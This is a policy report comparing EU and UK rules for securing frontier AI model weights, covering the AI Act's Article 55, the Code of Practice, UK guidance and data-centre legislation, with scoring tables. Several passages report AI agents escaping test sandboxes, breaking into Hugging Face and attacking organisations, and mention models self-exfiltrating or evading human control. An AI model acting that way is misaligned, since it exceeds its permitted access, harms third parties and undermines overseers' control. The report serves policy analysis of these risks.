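The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. It poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, because such abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so the duty would also cover a well-funded start-up that had barely begun selling its model.

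The Code's drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under these rules, according to a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They thought the threshold might have suited the few models it covered when the Act passed, but warned that it could soon become a poor test.

The Act mentions model weights in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, rather than in Article 55 itself. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, companies should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft, and can protect a model by securing its "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so a lab could hardly argue that adequate protection has nothing to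 do with weights.

The recital says that protection should suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". This lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, expect more protection from labs as their models become more dangerous, without a new law. It also lets a lab argue that its circumstances require less.

### The security goal and attacks by states

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in a process run by the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its security provisions are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, the Georgetown research group, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test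 and secure their models.

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The goal must also reflect what the signatory's models can do now and are expected to do later.

The goal does not expressly include attacks by states. States could count as "other expected threat actors", and a lab that hires former intelligence officers to keep out foreign spies would struggle to claim that it expects no such attacks. But the lab decides which threat actors it expects, and even if it includes states, it could count only their routine operations (SL4) and leave out their top-priority ones (SL5).

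Earlier drafts of the Code referred to RAND's SL3, but the final version does not require any of RAND's levels. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for companies whose models pose systemic risk, and the final version has ten.

Dropping SL3 probably changed the minimum less than it seems, because non-state outsiders and insiders are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. Losing a common measure for comparing labs matters more.

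RAND's work survived in another part of the Code. Before a lab puts a model on the market, it must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain how the lab's defences meet its security goal and how far they follow relevant standards or guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". An official text citing the study by name is unusually good evidence of influence. The duty in the Act itself owes little to the proposals of 2024 and 2025, because EU negotiators reached political agreement on the law in December 2023.

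Under the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, including the risks from theft. The lab makes this judgement itself but has to give the AI Office its reasons. Officials receive the report without redactions, except those required by national security law, so they should learn more about a lab's defences than the public does.

### Protecting the weights

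The Code lists specific measures for weights that a lab has not published. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change in its report. It may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

The lab must keep a register of every device and location that stores the model's weights, and its systems must raise an alert when someone copies them to a device the lab does not manage, such as an engineer's personal laptop. It must encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a dedicated security chip, so a copy would be useless without the keys. The lab may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

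Other measures protect the weights while the model is running. Where appropriate, the lab should use "confidential computing", which protects data inside the processor. This is hard to do well because, as the SL5 task force found, commercial AI chips were not designed to defend against physical attacks. The lab must also secure any software that can reach the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can come out. At least every six months, it must check who and what has access.

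The same heading covers physical security. The lab must admit only necessary staff to its data centres and regularly inspect the premises for unauthorised people and devices.

These measures apply until the lab publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They therefore cover models that customers already use online, which California's law is less explicit about. However, the whole security commitment stops applying to a model once someone has published the weights of a more capable one, seemingly because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier, so the Code may not require a lab to protect an older model for long, although Article 55 itself contains no such exception.

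### Insiders and independent tests

The Code's definition of insiders includes disgruntled employees, senior managers and infiltrators, as well as AI models that try to copy themselves out of the lab or sabotage its work.

A signatory must run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unpublished weights, who might reasonably get that access, or who have access to the systems that control it. It must train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and test staff integrity from time to time. It must also run models in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, and check training data for signs of tampering.

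Anthropic, which signed the Code, conceded in August 2026 that its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders. Whether that violates the Code depends on which insiders the company's security goal covered. A goal limited to ordinary disgruntled employees might satisfy the wording, even if the company's most dangerous models warranted stronger protection.

Outside checks are the weakest of the security provisions. The Code calls for regular independent reviews of a lab's defences only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large lab with an experienced security team could decide that its own expertise was enough. It would still have to arrange frequent break-in tests and pay outside researchers who find flaws in its public systems. Using government testers, as in Mitch and colleagues' strictest approach, would make it harder for a lab to choose a lenient examiner.

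### Reporting a stolen model

If a theft of weights hurt nobody, the Code would still require the lab to tell the AI Office within five days, while the American state laws would not require the lab to report it.

The five-day deadline applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers copying by people as well as by the model. The period starts when the lab learns that its model was involved. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

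The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the lab's response, as far as the lab knows them. It must also include the lab's recommendations to the authorities. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

This would give the AI Office an early warning, but the Office may not be best placed to act on it. It supervises products and has no intelligence service, so it would have to pass the report to agencies that could look for the thieves.

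The law is less clear for a company that has not signed the Code. The Act requires every developer of a covered model to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines them mainly by their consequences, such as death, damage to health or serious harm to property. A non-signatory could argue that a theft without such consequences is not a serious incident. The Commission would probably point to the Code, which it has approved as an adequate way to comply.

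### Signatories and companies that refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to securing model weights. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories at that time.

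A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice is still bound by Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company can show compliance in other ways, but the Act requires those ways to be adequate and lets the Commission assess them. Meta therefore has to show that its own protections are adequate, whereas OpenAI can start from measures the Commission has already accepted.

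### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to take specific measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. These experts would evaluate the model rather than try to break into the lab.

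The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with revenue of $10 billion could pay up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a lab just for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers. She added that the Commission's powers also cover labs based in the United States.

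The Commission has fewer people and less political freedom than these powers suggest. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, Donald Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs. Nearly all the labs the Commission might fine are also American.

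Officials first used the new powers in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had formally asked some developers of the most advanced models about their cybersecurity and physical protection. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the main aim was to learn how labs prevent people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, but according to Euractiv, those companies received separate questions about copyright.

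The August questions are the closest the EU has come to enforcing the protection of weights. They were requests for information and contained no finding that a lab had done anything wrong.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The better-known European cases concern AI agents that left their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Neither incident involved the theft of a lab's weights.

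Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. These are the same topics as in August, so reports from the two months may partly describe the same letters.

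On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

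The cases could test the duty in Article 55(1)(d) even though nobody stole any weights. The Code includes sandboxes among its security measures because a model that can escape one might also copy its own weights. If the Commission found OpenAI's sandbox inadequate, other labs would have a better idea of what "adequate" means.

### Does the Act cover models under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply to the incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

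Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service because it escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) covers both his argument and the Commission's.

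A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

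The Act's text gives both sides some support. The exemption is broadly worded, but Recital 115 calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code says that this includes development before a model reaches the market. The Commission has a better case if an escaped agent has harmed Europeans than if the agent has done nothing outside the lab.

The outcome also matters for stolen weights, because a lab may use its newest model in its own research for months before selling it. If Scannell is right, Article 55 might not protect that model until its release. The Commission's argument about market effects would not help much, because a spy agency secretly running a stolen model may have no visible effect on the European market. Signatories of the voluntary code have agreed to protect their models during development, but the code cannot extend the law. Models already on sale are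 a simpler case, and the August questions about theft would still apply whichever side wins.

### Threat warnings, vetting and computing sites

The NIS2 Directive, a 2022 EU cybersecurity law, requires every member state to have an incident response team that warns organisations about cyber threats and helps them deal with attacks. The directive covers cloud and data centre operators, so the company that hosts a lab's weights may receive these warnings even if the lab does not. This general warning system falls short of the intelligence briefings that Mitch and colleagues wanted.

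A newer EU plan on cybersecurity and AI, published in July 2026, focuses largely on protecting Europe's digital systems from weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, rather than on securing AI labs. The European Commission also plans an EU centre of expertise for evaluating models, which should be working in 2027. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* promises an important role for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, so some information was moving from labs to officials. It is less clear whether officials were warning labs about espionage.

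To vet lab staff, the EU relies on the background checks in the Code, which labs carry out themselves without access to intelligence files. The EU cannot easily add intelligence checks because its treaties leave national security to the member states, which also grant security clearances. A European scheme for screening lab staff would therefore need the member states' cooperation.

The EU also helps pay for AI computing. Its "AI factories" give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and in 2025 the Commission announced plans for up to five much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The EU could make this support depend on a site's security, as Biden's order did with federal land. It is unclear whether the terms for these sites require specific protections for model weights.

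Such terms would do little to protect the weights of OpenAI or Anthropic, which train their models elsewhere, but could matter to a European developer such as Mistral. Article 55 would apply in any case to a covered model on the European market, because the developer must protect the model's physical infrastructure even if someone else owns the building.

### Scores for December 2026

The Code could count as guidance or as a voluntary arrangement, and the table lists it as guidance, the firmer score. Security conditions on computing sites have no score because "none found" would suggest that the EU had set none, which is uncertain.

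| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to protect models, including weights | Binding duty | Requires "adequate" protection and sets no security level; may not cover models before release |
| Report thefts of weights | Binding duty | The Act requires reports of serious incidents; the Code counts weight theft among them and allows five days, but a non-signatory could dispute this |
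| Official security guidance for labs | Guidance | Detailed measures for weights; labs choose which attackers to defend against beyond outsiders without state backing and insiders |
| Threat briefings | Government programme | General warnings under NIS2, with no clear channel for intelligence on threats to labs |
| Vetting of lab staff | Guidance | Labs run the checks themselves, without government screening |
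| Publicly backed sites for AI computing | Government programme | Mainly meant to give European companies and researchers more computing power |
| Security conditions attached to those sites | Not scored | Terms on protecting weights unclear |

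## The United Kingdom's guidance and infrastructure rules

In December 2026, no British law specifically required a frontier developer to protect its model weights. The government had published advice on securing models, and a bill on the security of data centres and other essential services was in its last stages in Parliament. The bill's data-centre duties fall on whoever runs the building, which is often not the lab, because labs often rent space or computers from other companies. The EU, by contrast, places its duty on the company that offers the model, wherever it keeps the weights.

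### Advice on protecting models

The government first advised labs on securing model weights in October 2023, in a section of its paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The paper came out days before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It predates the proposals of 2024 and 2025, so it could not have drawn on them. At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for their unreleased weights. They did not commit to a specific level of security, and would face no penalty for breaking the promise.

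The technology department published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and apply to a bank that runs a chatbot as well as to a frontier lab. The code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for its basic provisions.

Several of those provisions would make theft harder. Under them, developers should keep an inventory of their assets, control access to their models and training systems, separate their development computers from the rest, and give confidential weights proportionate protection. Developers that let customers query a model through an interface should limit the rate of queries, which would also make distillation harder.

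The word "proportionate" doesn't specify which attackers a frontier lab should plan for, though it is sensible in a code that covers every kind of company. A lab at SL2 and a lab at SL4 could both follow the code. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about model weights, with a register of devices and rules on encryption keys.

The British government always meant the code to become an international standard, and it took the text to ETSI, a European standards body that Britain still belongs to after leaving the EU. In April 2025 ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which needed only the approval of ETSI's own members. ETSI then turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies also had to approve, and announced the standard in January 2026. The standard is still voluntary, and following it does not prove that a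 lab complies with the EU's AI Act.

The standard, which began as British advice, could still affect American labs. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their published safety frameworks, so they may have to address this one.

### What the security agencies offer

Three public bodies could plausibly warn labs about theft by states. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their networks. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises on physical and personnel security. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government.

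The NCSC publishes assessments that draw on classified intelligence. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, for example, combines it with academic research and information from companies. The assessment is strategic intelligence, but it covers how AI changes hacking in general. The NCSC also runs a free service that alerts British organisations, including any labs that sign up, to signs of an attack on their networks.

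RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and that it believed about three quarters of them were linked to states. The figures don't show how many involved AI companies.

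The NPSA's guidance comes closest to addressing model theft. *Secure Innovation*, written with the NCSC, warns young technology companies that foreign states may try to take their work through hacking, insiders, investors or business partners. This is useful for a start-up with 20 employees and no security team. A frontier lab that employs former intelligence officers probably knows most of it already, and would gain more from learning which of its projects a particular foreign intelligence service was targeting.

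AISI has the closest contact with the labs, but its work focuses on the models rather than on how well the servers that hold them are defended. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 12 October, describes more than 100 technical specialists who test what models can do and whether their safeguards work.

The day after Narayan's statement, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026). His speech included hostile states and AI among the main threats to Britain (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). The reported examples concern what terrorists and others might do with AI. The centre could also study threats to the companies that make AI, and would be well placed inside MI5 to do so,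 but nobody has publicly said that it will brief labs. If Google DeepMind receives private briefings in London, the public would not know about those either.

### Data centres as critical infrastructure

On 12 September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status they share with the energy and water systems. It was the first new designation in almost a decade. A dedicated team of officials would monitor threats to data centres. The designation imposed no obligations on operators, who would get priority help from the NCSC and other agencies in an emergency.

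AI Growth Zones followed in January 2025, when the government accepted a plan to attract more AI computing to Britain. In these zones it helps developers get planning permission and electricity, the two things most likely to delay a large data centre. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority is based, and later ones were in north-east England, Wales and Scotland.

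Like the American offer of federal land, the zones are mainly about speed and power. No known published condition requires a developer in a zone to protect model weights to a set level. The government could have asked for such protection in return for its help, as the Institute for Progress wanted the American government to do. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes British data-centre policy as mainly concerned with planning, energy, water and resilience.

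### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Under the bill, the 2024 designation of data centres would carry legal duties for operators. The bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which have imposed cybersecurity duties on energy, transport, health and some other essential services since 2018. Clause 4 of UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) adds data centres to the services covered.

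As introduced in November 2025, the bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts for "enterprise" data centres, which a company runs only for its own needs. Any site that trains frontier models would be far above both thresholds. But a finished model needs much less electricity than a training run, so a lab could keep a complete copy of its weights on a few servers in a building too small for the bill to cover.

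Operators would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to the systems their service depends on. They would also have to report significant incidents to their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of them and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* adds that they would have to alert customers who may be affected. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the NCSC would also receive the reports, and the duty would extend to serious security breaches that had not yet interrupted a service. This wider duty matters for espionage because careful spies avoid disrupting the systems they break into. Under the bill as introduced, the most serious failures could cost an operator £17 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover,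 whichever was higher.

The government's case for regulating data centres focuses more on outages than on espionage. A UK government factsheet describes an outage that disrupted patient care and cost a hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending, and it notes that 62 percent of large British businesses rely on data centre services. The government did not emphasise preventing model theft as a purpose of the bill, though better security and faster incident reporting would help with that too.

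The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Commons passed it in June and sent it to the House of Lords (MLex, 2026, *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*). In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cybersecurity (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December.

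Even with a quick agreement, the duties would have come into force only later. According to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, ministers would start them through secondary legislation, after the government had written codes of practice and operators had had time to prepare. Until ministers fix a date, the duties do not count as binding on this report's scale.

### Who would have to report a stolen model

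Suppose a lab rents space in a 50-megawatt data centre near London and keeps the weights of its newest model on its own servers there. An intruder disables the operator's electronic locks and steals the drives. Because the operator's security failed, the operator would probably have to report the break-in within 24 hours and warn the lab once the duties are in force.

Now suppose that hackers steal an engineer's password, log in to the lab's servers remotely and copy the weights over the lab's own connection. The data centre's doors, power and cooling all work normally, so the operator has no breach of its own to report and may never find out about the theft. The lab knows, but as a tenant it has no duty under the data-centre rules to tell anyone. Most of the routes that worry RAND are more like this second case, because the attacker exploits the lab's people, software or passwords.

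The NIS Regulations already apply to cloud services, so a provider such as Google or Microsoft must secure the platform it rents to an AI lab. The provider isn't responsible if the lab gives too many of its employees access to its model weights.

A lab could also be the operator. Google opened its own data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025. If that building is large enough, Google will have the operator's duties there, which could help protect any Gemini weights inside. The same weights on a Google server in Iowa would be outside the British rules. The bill therefore gives some protection to models stored in the British data centres it covers, which may not include a lab's best model.

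### The October amendment on AI

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to add AI to the bill and promised secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that ministers wanted to protect hospitals and utilities against AI-related risks, including systems that evade human control. Narayan's list of possible measures included reports of near misses and better study of AI incidents.

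The clause may apply to the labs themselves. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data centre relies on a model, regulators could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, even if it is abroad. Smith thinks the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith opposes the clause, however, and the secondary legislation could be much narrower.

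Even on Smith's reading, the clause would protect weights only indirectly. A regulator of essential services wants to know whether a hospital can depend on a model, and the model keeps working for the hospital even if a foreign state copies its weights. Ministers might still use the power to ask for protection against theft, but none of the purposes the government has publicly described requires it.

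In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government was also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such powers would resemble the American directive to Anthropic in June, which did not address the lab's security.

### Vetting of lab staff

Britain has no vetting scheme specifically for AI labs. Government clearances require a sponsor and a suitable role, as in the United States, so a DeepMind researcher can't apply for one independently. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes voluntary advice on screening job applicants and managing insider risk.

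The nearest thing to government screening is a visa rule, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. To keep knowledge away from foreign weapons programmes, the Foreign Office checks some foreign researchers before they come to Britain to do advanced work on sensitive subjects. The scheme can apply to company researchers as well as academics, but it exempts Americans and EU citizens, among others, and doesn't cover British staff. Researchers are checked only once, before they arrive, so the scheme cannot catch someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later.

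### The frontier AI bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and listed no bill to achieve it. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the labs' voluntary agreements with the government legally binding and give AISI more independence.

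Ministers delayed the frontier AI bill in early 2025, reportedly in part to stay aligned with the Trump administration. By that summer Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. That session began, but the government had not published a frontier AI bill by early December 2026.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI depends on companies voluntarily letting it test their models. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a release. Among other measures, it wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. The ten gaps do not include model theft, but the committee wants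 enforceable rules on containing models during training and internal use, which could require some of the same defences as preventing theft.

It is unclear whether the promised bill would have covered weights. Kyle mostly had the testing agreements in mind, but the labs' promise in Seoul to protect their weights was also voluntary, so a bill that made such promises law could have included it.

### Punishing the thief

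The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain, copy or disclose a trade secret without authorisation on behalf of a foreign power, or with the intention of benefiting one, if the person knows or ought to know that they have no authorisation. The maximum sentence is ten years. Hacking was already illegal, but the new offence also applies to an employee who has legitimate access to model weights and copies them for a foreign intelligence service.

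The Act's definition of a trade secret fits model weights well. The information must be commercially valuable, not generally known to experts in the field, and of a kind its owner would be expected to keep secret. The owner need not have taken any measures to protect it. A spy who copied weights from an unlocked computer would therefore still be guilty, and the lab would have broken no duty under the Act by leaving the computer unlocked.

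This is reasonable criminal law, since a victim's carelessness should not excuse the thief, but it gives the lab no reason to improve its security. A conviction also can't recover stolen weights. The threat of prison may deter an engineer who lives in London with a family, but a hacker in another country's intelligence service will probably never be tried in a British court.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 addresses the risk that foreign states will get AI technology by buying into companies instead of stealing it. Buyers need the government's approval before they take a large stake in a company that works in certain areas of AI. This requirement is binding and partly specific to AI, but it covers who owns a company, not how well the company protects its models.

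### Google DeepMind and the reach of British law

Google DeepMind shows the limits of what Britain could do. It has its headquarters in London, where many of its researchers work, but Google bought it in 2014, long before the investment law. Britain can regulate the London offices, the British companies that employ people there and any data centre on British soil. Parliament could require strict vetting for every London employee who can read Gemini's weights, but the requirement would not cover colleagues in California with the same access, and a spy could obtain the weights through any one of them.

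The National Security Act applies to conduct in Britain, and to thefts committed entirely abroad if a British person or company holds the secret. A theft from DeepMind's British company could therefore be a crime under British law even if the thief never entered the country, although prosecutors might have to argue about whether that company or its American parent controlled the weights.

Britain could also do what the EU has done and apply a duty to any company that offers its models in the country. The committee observed that most advanced models come from companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, but this is more a practical difficulty than a legal one. Google has staff and property in London that a court could reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there too, but they could delay a release in Britain if they disliked the rules.

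That threat is somewhat credible. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. British companies also need the newest models to find flaws in their own software. But the EU's binding duty has not driven the main American labs out of its market, and 11 percent is not much higher than 7. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so it would have less bargaining power.

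The government already depends on AI labs for access to the models it tests. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the labs and the American government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. AISI was by then evaluating Gemini 4 Argon. If the government has to negotiate for early access even to a model developed partly in London, it may be reluctant to threaten the developer with fines over its security.

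### Scores for December 2026

Threat briefings count as a programme because the NCSC's warnings are a standing service, like the EU's general warning system. The general duty to protect weights barely qualifies as "proposed only" under the rule for announced intentions, because ministers never said what the frontier AI bill would require. The National Security Act has no score because its prohibition applies to thieves rather than labs.

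| Recommendation | Score | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Official security guidance for labs | Guidance | The 2025 code, now a European Standard, covers weights briefly and sets no security level |
| Threat briefings | Government programme | General warnings and advice on theft by states; no known channel specifically for frontier labs |
| Vetting of lab staff | Guidance | General NPSA advice; visa checks cover some foreign researchers |
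| Clearances for lab staff outside government work | None found | Ordinary clearances require a sponsor and a suitable role |
| Publicly supported sites for AI computing | Government programme | AI Growth Zones offer help with planning and power; no known condition on protecting weights |
| Security duties on data-centre operators | Proposed only | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still in Parliament; a lab that rents space would not have the operator's duties |
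| Promise by labs to protect weights | Voluntary arrangement | Made in Seoul in 2024, with no set level and no penalty |
| General duty on labs to protect weights | Proposed only | Ministers promised binding rules for frontier developers in 2024 but published no bill; it might not have covered weights |

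## Why some recommendations were adopted and others stalled

Several causes affected which recommendations governments adopted. Most of the measures the US government adopted placed little burden on the labs, and the change of president explains most of those it reversed. Officials responded quickly to alarming events in 2026, but mostly addressed problems other than the theft of model weights. Several of these causes often favour the same outcome, so the cases where they conflict are the most useful for judging how much each one mattered.

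### Cost to the labs

Governments may simply have chosen whatever burdened the labs least. Mitch and colleagues rated their four approaches in a way that helps to test this idea:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for government suppliers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
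| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements and include no cost figures. By December 2026 the federal government had adopted parts of the lightest approach, such as public warnings and advice. It had also ordered that defence suppliers meet security conditions, which resembles the second approach, but it had enacted nothing from the heaviest.

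The state laws also fit this pattern, because a lab can keep its costs down by promising little. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) interprets the Illinois act as requiring safeguards against theft and tampering, but the act lets each developer decide how strong those safeguards should be.

The burden on labs may also explain why requests for SL5 made so little progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two lowest levels of protection for a lab's research ideas impose little burden, while the two highest would probably change how the whole organisation works. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that labs use internally, warns that proposals which ignore such burdens will lead to more inertia.

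Cost does not easily explain what happened to President Biden's reporting rule. The rule asked labs only to describe their security, which is among the cheapest duties a law can impose, but President Trump still revoked it. Cost also does not easily explain the European Union's security duty, which became law even though it binds every developer of a covered model and carries large fines. The AI Act softens the duty by requiring only "adequate" protection, and concern about cost may have influenced that wording.

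Some recommendations that would have placed very little burden on the labs also stalled, including faster clearances, an information-sharing centre and a single lead agency. These would have required government staff, money or a decision about which agency was in charge, which RAND's ratings don't reflect because they cover only the burden on industry.

Most of the measures governments adopted imposed little burden, but officials were willing to impose a heavy burden when they were worried enough. The export directive of June 2026, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented, led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

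### Bills that Congress had to pass

Congress passes few laws on AI, but it passes a defence bill every year. Sections 6601 and 1513 became law in a 1,259-page defence bill, where, Kraus observes, AI provisions may attract less news coverage. The previous year's defence bill gave the NSA's AI Security Center a legal basis. The revival of the 2015 information-sharing act also depended on a bill that Congress urgently needed to pass, the one that reopened the government in November 2025.

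Stand-alone bills did worse. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists several federal AI proposals from that year and reports that none had reached a floor vote by 20 September. One was Senator Marsha Blackburn's March proposal, the TRUMP America AI Act, which called for compulsory outside audits. Another, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, but it was only two days old on 20 September, so its lack of progress shows little.

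Being in the defence bill may have helped some recommendations become law, but they may also have got into the bill because nobody important opposed them. Negotiators can include such provisions more easily, and section 6601 lost most of the detail in the earlier playbook bills before it became law. The defence bill is also a more natural place for orders to the NSA and terms for military suppliers than for creating a Commerce Department regulator with power over every lab.

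This explanation applies only to Congress. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all passed laws devoted to AI, and presidents issued their orders without legislation.

### The change of president

All three American measures scored "withdrawn" came from the Biden administration: the reporting duty, the controls on weights sent abroad, and the security conditions for data centres on federal land. Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty on his first day in office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says his administration systematically dismantled Biden's work on AI safety in its first year.

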